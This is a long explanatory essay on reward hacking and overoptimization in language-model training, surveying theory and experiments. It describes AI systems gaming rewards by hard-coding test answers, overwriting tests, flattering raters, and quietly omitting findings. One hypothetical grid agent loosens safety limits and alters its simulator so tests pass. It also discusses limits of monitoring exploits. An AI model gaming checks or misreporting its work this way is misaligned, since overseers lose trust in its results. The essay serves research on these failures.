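# Does Training on a Flawed Reward Make AI Models Less Capable?

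## The question, its terms and the two opposing arguments

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they score something they can measure, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a reader prefers one answer to another. Models sometimes find ways to raise their score without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking and have documented it in video games, simulated robots and language models.

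If training on a flawed reward makes a model worse at everything, the problem is partly self-limiting, because a developer who trains too hard on that reward gets a bad model and notices. If a model can keep gaining ability while it exploits its reward, the problem lacks that limit, and the most capable systems may also be the best at exploiting flawed rewards. Supporters of both views often don't specify which kind of ability they mean.

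### How a language model comes to have a reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to improve its predictions. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a fair amount of knowledge about how people reason. A pretrained model therefore has broad abilities before anyone gives it a reward.

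Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a prompt, draws several answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more probable. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method dating from 2024, the adjustment depends on how each answer's score compares with the rest of its batch. The essay *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes the update as moving probability from the losers to the winners. If two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each success then gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

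The scores come from either a *reward model* or a *verifier*. A reward model is a second network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Training a model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer and returns the reward. One example is a set of unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones.

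Either way, the score is a *proxy reward*, an approximation of what the developers want. Unit tests cover a limited number of inputs, and human raters can only judge what they notice. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, also includes benchmark scores, which are a proxy for competence at a task. The *true reward* is the score that would measure what the developers want. Developers would train on it if they had it in usable form, so experiments use a substitute for it, usually a stronger "gold" model or an exact checker. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. By that standard, nearly every reward in use is misspecified to some degree.

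Developers also need to measure how far training has moved a policy from the model it started as, and they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. It is much larger when training makes a rare behavior universal than when it makes a common one universal. Suppose a coding model has only two responses to a bug: a genuine fix, which it gives 99% of the time, and a hard-coded answer that passes the tests without fixing the bug, which it gives 1% of the time. If training makes the genuine fix certain, the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If training makes the hard-coded answer certain, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

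Many training setups therefore subtract a divergence penalty from the reward, with a coefficient that the developer tunes, as RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* explains. If a pass is worth 1, the genuine fix passes 40% of the time and the hard-coded answer always passes, then a policy that always attempts the genuine fix nets 0.40. With a coefficient of 0.1, a policy that always hard-codes nets more, at 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. With a coefficient of 0.2, it nets only 0.08. The penalty discourages improbable exploits, but a large enough reward outweighs it.

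### The boat that never finished its race

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which human players try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would be a good enough measure of racing to train on.

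The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing its turns to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for steps along the way as well as for the final outcome. The added rewards changed which policy was best, so the learning algorithm worked correctly when it produced a boat that was skilled at the proxy but poor at the intended task. A perfect learner given the same points would circle too, and a less capable one might never have found the lagoon or managed the timing.

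*Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, is getting a high proxy reward in a way the developers did not intend. Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarks of the boat that people know reward hacking when they see it. Subtler cases, such as an answer that is slightly too flattering, are harder to recognize. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay from March 2026, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. In the first, a model exploits a misspecified reward during training, which nobody can diagnose without knowing the reward. In the second, which the essay calls task gaming, a finished model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, for instance by overwriting the tests. The two often occur together, since training that rewards tampering with tests yields models that tamper with tests. But either can occur without the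 other. A reward model that favors flattery can produce a model that flatters users but games no task, and training a model on documents about reward hacking can produce task gaming without a flawed reward. Counts of cheating by released models measure task gaming, so they are not enough to establish what a flawed reward did in training.

*Overoptimization*, a narrower term than reward hacking, is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A model can hack its reward without overoptimizing. If it cheats on 5% of its tasks and improves at the other 95% without cheating, its true reward may rise throughout training.

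### Three things that "competence" can mean

The boat agent learned only one game, so its case leaves most of the question unanswered. A language model already has abilities in law, chemistry and cooking before a developer trains it on code, and a flawed coding reward might damage some of these abilities but not others.

*Intended-task performance* is how well the model does the task the reward was meant to measure. *General competence* is its ability on unrelated tasks, which researchers estimate with broad benchmarks. An *alignment tax* is the general competence a model loses when it is trained to be safe or to follow its developers' wishes. *Recoverable ability* is what the model can still do on the intended task once the exploit is closed or the model is told not to use it. The table gives invented figures for a coding model that learned to hard-code the answers to visible tests.

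| What is measured | How | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Visible tests passed | 45% | 98% |
| Intended-task performance | Hidden tests passed, exploit open | 40% | 15% |
| General competence | Broad exam in other subjects | 70% | 70% |
| Recoverable ability | Hidden tests passed, exploit closed | 40% | 44% |

This model has kept all of its general competence, and it writes slightly better code than before when it cannot hard-code. But a user who wants working code has good reason to call it ruined. The claim that reward hacking made the model worse is therefore true for one row of the table and false for the two rows below it.

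### The case that the problem limits itself

Several separate considerations suggest that a flawed reward wears down the model it trains.

An exploit takes the place of real work, so each time a hard-coded answer earns the reward, training strengthens hard-coding rather than the habit of tracing a bug to its cause. The exploit can also stop learning altogether. In the GRPO example above, if all eight attempts pass by the same trick, each scores 1 and the average is 1. Every difference from the average is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the batch. A developer may have paid for thousands of hard problems that no longer provide any training signal.

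A model's good sense comes largely from pretraining, and the model may also lose some of it if training makes it drift far from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that the amount a model forgets tracks its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. But they also found that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the starting point. An exploit that takes only a small change in behavior won't necessarily make the model much worse at other things.

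Reward hacking also makes models harder to sell, because nobody wants a coding assistant that fakes its results. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 essay that urges more research on the problem, grants that companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of hacking because it makes their models less usable and holds back further reinforcement learning. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* likewise assumes that nobody would use a model that cheats egregiously for AI research, and notes that developers may simply discard such a model.

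This commercial argument is probably the most widely persuasive, but it is about developers' choices rather than the model's abilities. A company can reject a highly capable model because it cheats. Developers can also reject a model only for cheating they can detect, and according to the same essay, cheating is easier to hide in some kinds of work than in others. The easiest way to raise a coding benchmark score without flagrant fraud may be to make the model better at coding. Success in safety research is harder to measure, so a model could leave out an awkward finding and still appear to have done the job. Commercial pressure might therefore remove models that cheat crudely while models that cheat subtly stay in use.

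### The case that skill and exploitation grow together

The opposing argument is that models have to find exploits, and the harder ones take skill. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, many recorded hacks would have been beyond any model from before 2024, even one inclined to try them. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning teaches persistence, inventiveness, a willingness to try long shots and perhaps attention to how the grading works. Most of those traits also help with honest work.

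Errors in skill are also easier to correct than errors in aims. A model that calls a function incorrectly gets an error message and can try again without a developer's help, but a model that habitually flatters its raters gets a good rating. Across thousands of training tasks, each with its own flaws, careful reading and planning raise the reward nearly everywhere, whereas exploiting a particular flaw raises it only where that flaw occurs. Sloppy rewards can therefore still build general skill, though they are much less dependable at producing the aims their designers intended.

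Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that "reality hits back" when a belief is wrong, because predictions based on it fail. In his view, nothing comparable happens when an aim fits the training cases but departs from the designers' wishes elsewhere.

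In 2022 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, built the idea into a forecast that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that once a system is able enough to work well in situations far from its training, its skills will carry over but its good behavior will not. He compares general ability to an "attractor well" because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so different learners develop similar abilities. But he argues that the goal those abilities serve is a free parameter, and no similar pull draws it towards what people want. His precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection favored whatever spread genes and produced creatures who enjoy sex and good food. When those creatures became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares expects AI to go through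 a comparable transition, which he calls a "sharp left turn".

Ngo and colleagues describe a policy with two parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates how good the result is. Better predictions normally reduce mistakes, but if the estimate is biased, they make the policy more effective at reaching the wrong result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed this split between skill and goal in a small video game. An agent trained with a coin always at the end of the level could still run levels well after the coin moved, but it often ran straight past the coin.

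Soares's forecast is about how systems far more capable than those of 2022 will behave outside training, so it does not imply that every flawed reward adds ability. The forecast is also hard to test. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he could not name the thresholds in advance. Good answers to moral questions would not change it. He acknowledged that, inconveniently, skeptics of his view would probably stay skeptical until it was too late.

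### Replies, and a claim in the other direction

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that training also corrects models that go against human preferences. Developers train on preference data with the same methods they use for everything else, and a model that lies loses reward whenever a rater catches it. The rejoinder is that a lie the rater misses gains reward, because training follows the rater's score and not the rater's interests. The dispute then becomes a practical one about how often raters and verifiers miss lies and errors, and whether they miss more as models improve.

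Other replies dispute different steps of the argument. Directing a capable model seems far cheaper than making one. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarize text cost thousands. Alignment may only have to direct a model toward a concept of human wishes that it already learned in pretraining. The evolutionary precedent is also weak, since people still pursue food, status and children, the things selection could act on directly. And ability may rise smoothly, which would give developers time to test each method on a slightly weaker system first. A more radical objection is that a trained model need not pursue reward at all. Rewards adjust weights, and the resulting habits may have little to do with the score. On that view, a reward that is unsafe to maximize can still be useful for training if it mostly reinforces good habits.

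In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge reversed the slogan, arguing that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, small children know what they want long before they can bring it about, and a reward model is often a small addition to a much larger network. He also argued that people discuss their values so often in pretraining text that models learn about values with almost no extra training. A cautious system can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, but no equally simple rule exists for acting well under uncertainty.

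Much of this is plausible, but it mostly shows that models can *recognize* what people want, while Soares's claim is about what they will pursue. Millidge also allows an exception that covers the situation in dispute. He says a reward model may have exploitable weaknesses, which a policy could find if it is much more powerful than the reward model and optimizes directly against it without restraint. Even a reward model that judges nearly all answers correctly is a poor guide for a policy that is optimized toward the answers it misjudges. Good behavior also doesn't reliably spread from one setting to another. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that one kind of alignment training failed to carry over to realistic chat and agent tests.

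By the summer of 2026 the argument had moved to how much reinforcement learning ("RL") to use. *We need to RL less* blames the cheating of recent models on too much of it. Labs prefer tasks that a model will probably fail on one try but pass at least once in 64. According to the essay, training on tasks that hard removes any behavior that does not help the model score, including its better tendencies. The essay proposes training on easier tasks, which a model passes in about four tries, and leaving the heavy training to smaller models that specialize in programming. The evidence is indirect, mainly recent incidents and research at Anthropic that links cheating to an internal state resembling desperation, which appears when a model keeps failing at a task.

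Readers objected to the loss of capability. One wished the author luck in getting people to give up capabilities. Another supposed that an easy task adds a tenth as much ability as a hard one and a hundredth as much misalignment. A lab could then train on ten times as many easy tasks and reach the same ability with a tenth of the misalignment. Nobody in the exchange had measurements. The author hoped that a more honest model might be useful enough to make up for the lost capability, but admitted to not knowing. The objection is still relevant here because easing off would sacrifice nothing if hard training on imperfect rewards were already making models less capable.

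### What would count as evidence

Both sides expect a model to perform worse on the intended task while an exploit stays open, so even a steep drop in that performance does not show which side is right. To help distinguish them, researchers can train a model on an exploitable reward, pause at intervals to close the exploit, and retest the model on the intended task and on unrelated ones.

The self-limiting view would be supported if general competence and recoverable ability fell as cheating rose, if training runs broke down into nonsense before the model became very good at anything, or if the models that cheated most were the weakest among comparable models. The growing-together view would be supported if the model did as well as ever, or better, once the exploit was gone, and if its exploits became more elaborate as its honest skills improved.

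Such an experiment also needs a control, a copy of the same starting model trained for just as long on a reward without the flaw. The model trained on the flawed reward can become more capable than it was before training and still end up less capable than the control. In that case, cheating would have wasted part of the training without removing any ability, and a developer could make up the difference by training for longer.

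## What theory predicts about optimizing an imperfect reward

The simplest model of a flawed reward treats the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus a random error X, so that U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero. An answer with proxy score u then has an expected true reward of

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)),

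where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a proxy score of 4 predicts a true reward of 2. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true rewards, the same score predicts only 0.4.

High proxy scores overstate the true reward because they come partly from quality and partly from luck. But the fraction that comes from quality is always above zero, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true reward. A developer who trains on this proxy gets less true reward than the score indicates, but never does better by stopping early.

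*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds how much a policy can gain in a related model, where the true rewards are normally distributed and the developer knows them only through comparisons of pairs of answers. The gain is at most σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. A divergence of 2 limits the gain to 2σ, and a divergence of 8 limits it to 4σ. The comparisons impose a separate limit, beyond which further optimization cannot be relied on to add anything. This limit rises very slowly, from about 3.9σ when pM is a thousand to 5.4σ when it is a million.

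A ceiling is still not a decline. Experiments on learned reward models do find overoptimization, so real proxies must violate the simple model somewhere.

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four kinds. *Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of luck in the formula above. In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks quality in ordinary cases but not at the extremes that optimization reaches. For example, raters who compare answers of 50 to 300 words may prefer the longer ones, and a reward model trained on their choices can then give high scores to 3,000-word answers that nobody wants. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Adding citations doesn't make a writer careful, for instance, even though careful writers cite more sources. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with other aims games the measure on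 purpose.

### Rare and enormous errors

Even errors unrelated to quality can wipe out the gain in true reward if a few of them are huge. In this example, a reward model scores 99.9% of answers perfectly but adds 100 points to the other 0.1%, chosen at random. True rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The table shows the average true reward of answers that clear a given proxy score, both here and in the equal-variance model.

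| Minimum proxy score | Average true reward, normal errors | Average true reward, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The glitchy reward model is the better of the two with a cutoff of 2. But with a cutoff of 5, it passes more than 3,000 glitches for every answer that deserves its score, and the average true reward falls back to what randomly picked answers would get.

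Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), while the true reward has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then brings the expected true reward back to its average without selection. The "catastrophe" in the title is the loss of the whole gain, and the policy ends up no worse than the model it started as.

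A KL penalty gives little protection against such errors. Suppose the reward mistakenly gives 10,000 points to a piece of nonsense that the base model writes once in 100 million answers. A policy that writes it once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains 10 points on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.01, the same as for the coding model in the previous section that went from 99% genuine fixes to 100%. Kwa and colleagues showed that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy always has both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. With a light-tailed reward, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

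Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but the cap can itself misspecify the reward. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed on both random strings of tokens and text from a chat model, though one result was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best such string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a divergence of about 13, a very small gain for so large a divergence. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so a rarer error that produces a higher score could exist.

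If light-tailed reward models still produce overoptimization, it is probably because their errors depend on quality. The reassuring theorem no longer holds in that case, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then nearly all middling ones with errors that happen to raise their scores, so the true reward levels off at an ordinary value. The true reward falls below its starting point only if the proxy favors something harmful, or favors something harmless at the expense of something the developer needs.

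### When one good crowds out another

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) explains such a decline geometrically. The paper represents each policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, after which it can only move along that face.

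A small example shows how sliding can reverse the effect on the true reward. A coding agent has up to one hour to spend on fixing bugs and writing comments. Each hour of bug fixing adds 2 points to the true reward, which is the developer's gain, and 1 point to the proxy reward. Each hour of writing comments adds 1 point to the true reward and 2 to the proxy. The agent starts out idle, and the steepest way to raise its proxy reward is to add two minutes of comments for every minute of fixing. When the hour is full, at 20 minutes of fixing and 40 of comments, the proxy reward is 1.67 and the true reward is 1.33. From then on, each extra minute of comments replaces a minute of bug fixing, so the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. Training ends with an hour of comments, a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1.

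The two rewards conflict only once the agent is using the whole hour, and until then almost any training helps. Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose a method for stopping training early. The agent in the example ends up performing worse than at its peak but better than when it started, and it still knows how to fix bugs.

The loss can be much greater if the omitted good is essential. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose fixed reward covers only some of them. They prove that optimizing this incomplete reward eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. They assume that resources are limited, that each attribute has diminishing returns, and that each further gain in an attribute uses more resources than the last.

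Diminishing returns explain why the true reward can fall without limit. Suppose a developer values accuracy and polish equally, the true reward is the sum of the logarithms of the effort spent on each, and the proxy counts only polish. With 100 units of effort split evenly, the true reward is 7.8. With 99 units on polish and 1 on accuracy, it is 4.6. Moving all but a hundredth of a unit to polish then raises the proxy reward by only 0.01 but lowers the true reward to zero, and further cuts to accuracy push it below zero. The result depends on the proxy staying fixed and the optimizer continuing to pursue tiny gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can benefit when some of the assumptions don't hold.

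### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A developer might want a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and training that raises the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward.

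They illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Ignoring small differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

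The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can randomize its choices. For example, when the proxy ignores only the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen 90% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Switching from the second robot to the first raises the proxy reward but nearly halves the true one.

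Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the robot may use any mixture of actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. With any other proxy, some small change to the mixture raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, because both are weighted sums of how often the policy does each thing. The result still holds if the comparison is limited to policies that already score well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is restricted more tightly, such as to a finite list.

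This shows that a bad step exists but doesn't predict that training will take it. The definition also counts conflicts that hardly matter. For example, a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty makes a dishwashing reward hackable, though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter test, under which reward hacking occurs only when training on the proxy lowers the true reward below that of the starting policy. By that test, neither the comment-writing agent nor the policy with the rare 10,000-point error has hacked its reward.

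### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier returns pass or fail, so its errors can't be enormous, but it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether such mistakes only slow learning down or can reverse it. In their model of GRPO, the answer depends on one number, J, which is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

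Suppose a model gets half its attempts right. One verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.7. The average reward is 0.55. Right answers earn 0.35 more than that on average and wrong answers earn 0.35 less, so training makes the model more accurate. A worse verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J = −0.1. The average reward is again 0.55, but right answers now earn 0.05 less than average and wrong answers earn 0.05 more, so training makes the model less accurate. If this continues, the average reward rises to 0.60 as accuracy falls to zero.

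In the full model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at a rate of −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ, where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Every factor other than J is positive, so p falls when J is positive and rises when J is negative. When J is positive, noise slows training. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect verifier. When J is negative, a KL penalty can prevent total failure, but the model still settles at a higher error rate than it started with.

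Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts. The model solved about 13% of held-out problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with a perfect verifier, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. At J = 0, its accuracy barely changed. The kind of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% with a verifier whose only errors were rejecting right answers, and 14.6% with one whose only errors were accepting wrong answers. The runs were too short to confirm that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

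A verifier with negative J is worse than a coin toss, and ordinary test suites are much better than that. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with real but incomplete suites, which are well inside the safe region. On average, wrong answers did not increase in any of the three families of runs. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to solutions with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

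More seriously, the theory assumes that mistakes fall at random on right and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that errors a policy can learn to trigger do far more harm than random ones. For example, a test suite that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones has J = 0.99. If that 1% consists of all the hard-coded answers, each one passes every time and is rewarded as much as a right answer. Training removes the other wrong answers and leaves the hard-coded ones. Once only hard-coded wrong answers remain, the suite accepts 100% of wrong answers and J is 0. Measuring J before training would not have revealed the problem. Even random errors can do more damage than the formula predicts, as in a Llama-3.1-8B run cited by Gupta and Joshi that collapsed at J = 0.4.

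### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze exploitable errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training against a verifier. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, and they treat training as gradient flow, which follows the reward gradient in infinitely small steps with no sampling noise. Let p now be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is then p, and the rate of correct answers is p(1 − q).

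Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers at first and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 80%. If 40% of accepted answers are now wrong, correctness has dropped to 48% even though the reward went up. If only 20% are wrong, correctness has risen to 64%. Exploits have also risen, from 6% of all answers to 16%, so the model exploits the verifier more often while doing the task better. Correctness falls only when the loss from the growing share of exploits outweighs the gain from rising acceptance, or p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt, where p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

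Two influences determine whether exploits make up a growing share of accepted answers. The first, which the paper calls hack bias, is a feedback loop in which the more often the model exploits the verifier, the more its training reinforces exploits. The second is the overlap between learning to answer correctly and learning to cheat. If a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones raises the likelihood of exploits even more, learning to answer correctly also pushes up the share of exploits. Paying closer attention to the test file might have this effect. The overlap can also be negative, and learning to do the task properly then displaces exploits if the effect is strong enough to outweigh the feedback loop. Both influences shift as the model changes, so a share that is growing at one point in training may not keep growing.

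Moya and colleagues also proved that no monitor can detect exploits from the records of a training run alone if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be identical if every accepted answer were right. No correction based on those records can guarantee fewer exploits without a loss of right answers. This weakens the idea that developers will notice the damage from a bad reward and limit it. They have to check some accepted answers by other means, and in the paper's experiments such audits reduced exploits and raised correctness.

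### Competence as the source of danger

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the argument to its extreme by studying an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever policy maximizes a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They write that catastrophic risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence." A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward may make the world uninhabitable.

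Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent could hardly get a code change accepted. A very capable one loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of blackout.

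The developers could patch that flaw. The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information they would need to exclude every such flaw beforehand. The bound is the information needed to tell safe outcomes from typical ones, divided by a, the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable single outcome. It grows as a shrinks because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the reward has to identify many alternatives. If telling safe outcomes from typical ones takes about 2.3 bits and a is one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, while a single comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit.

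The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since reward models learn from similar cases. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would probably remain huge, but that depends on how attainable the groups are. If the agent can nearly always reach one broad and safe group, such as "the grid keeps running as it does now," the multiplier shrinks to about one.

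They also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any budget of information about the true reward, there is some proxy and some degree of restraint with which an agent does better than one that knows nothing about that reward. The comment-writing agent is in a similar position at the moment its hour fills up.

Their theorem assumes competence by defining the agent as one that finds the best policy for its proxy, so it is not evidence that training on a flawed reward leaves a model's abilities intact. They also note that today's systems typically stop training early and run with fixed weights, so these systems may not be maximizing any outcome.

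*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a November follow-up by the same authors, points out that theorists often compare an agent with the best possible one, though an agent can fall short of the best without hurting anybody. The paper proposes asking instead whether people are worse off than if no agent had been deployed. The choice of comparison also matters for the milder results. The comment-writing agent achieves half of the best possible true reward and three quarters of its own peak, but it is still better than no agent.

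### What the theorems leave out

Nearly all of these results concern the true reward, which corresponds to performance on the intended task, and do not address general competence. Skalse and colleagues treat a policy as a table of action probabilities, and Rad and colleagues track the probability of a wrong answer to one prompt at a time. Neither model includes a second subject, such as chemistry, that the agent could forget while learning to cheat at code. Moya and colleagues do use a single set of weights for every answer, but they measure correctness only on the task being trained.

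The theoretical support is slightly stronger for recoverable ability. In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model, a bad verifier makes right answers increasingly rare but never quite eliminates them, so switching to a good verifier would eventually bring them back. In actual training, which uses small batches, the recovery could stall. At the 0.16% accuracy that their worst run reached, only about one in 80 batches of eight attempts contains a right answer, and the model learns nothing about how to be right from a batch without one.

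Several of the more pessimistic theorems also require the optimizer to stay capable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agents must keep finding small gains in the proxy long after the true reward has collapsed, and Marklund and colleagues' agents must understand their environment well enough to exploit it. If a flawed reward damaged that understanding, the predicted harm would stop growing.

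## Experiments on over-optimizing learned reward models

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because they would have to judge a policy's answers at many stages of training and for many reward models, and the differences between stages are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (weights), which they called the gold model. The later experiments in this section use much the same arrangement.

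### A large model in place of people

The policies were versions of GPT-3 that had already learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model, whose scores were not used in the optimization.

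Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, they generated n answers to a prompt with the policy and kept the one the proxy scored highest. A larger n means stronger optimization, but the policy's weights never change. The second method was reinforcement learning, which updates the weights. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in many small steps.

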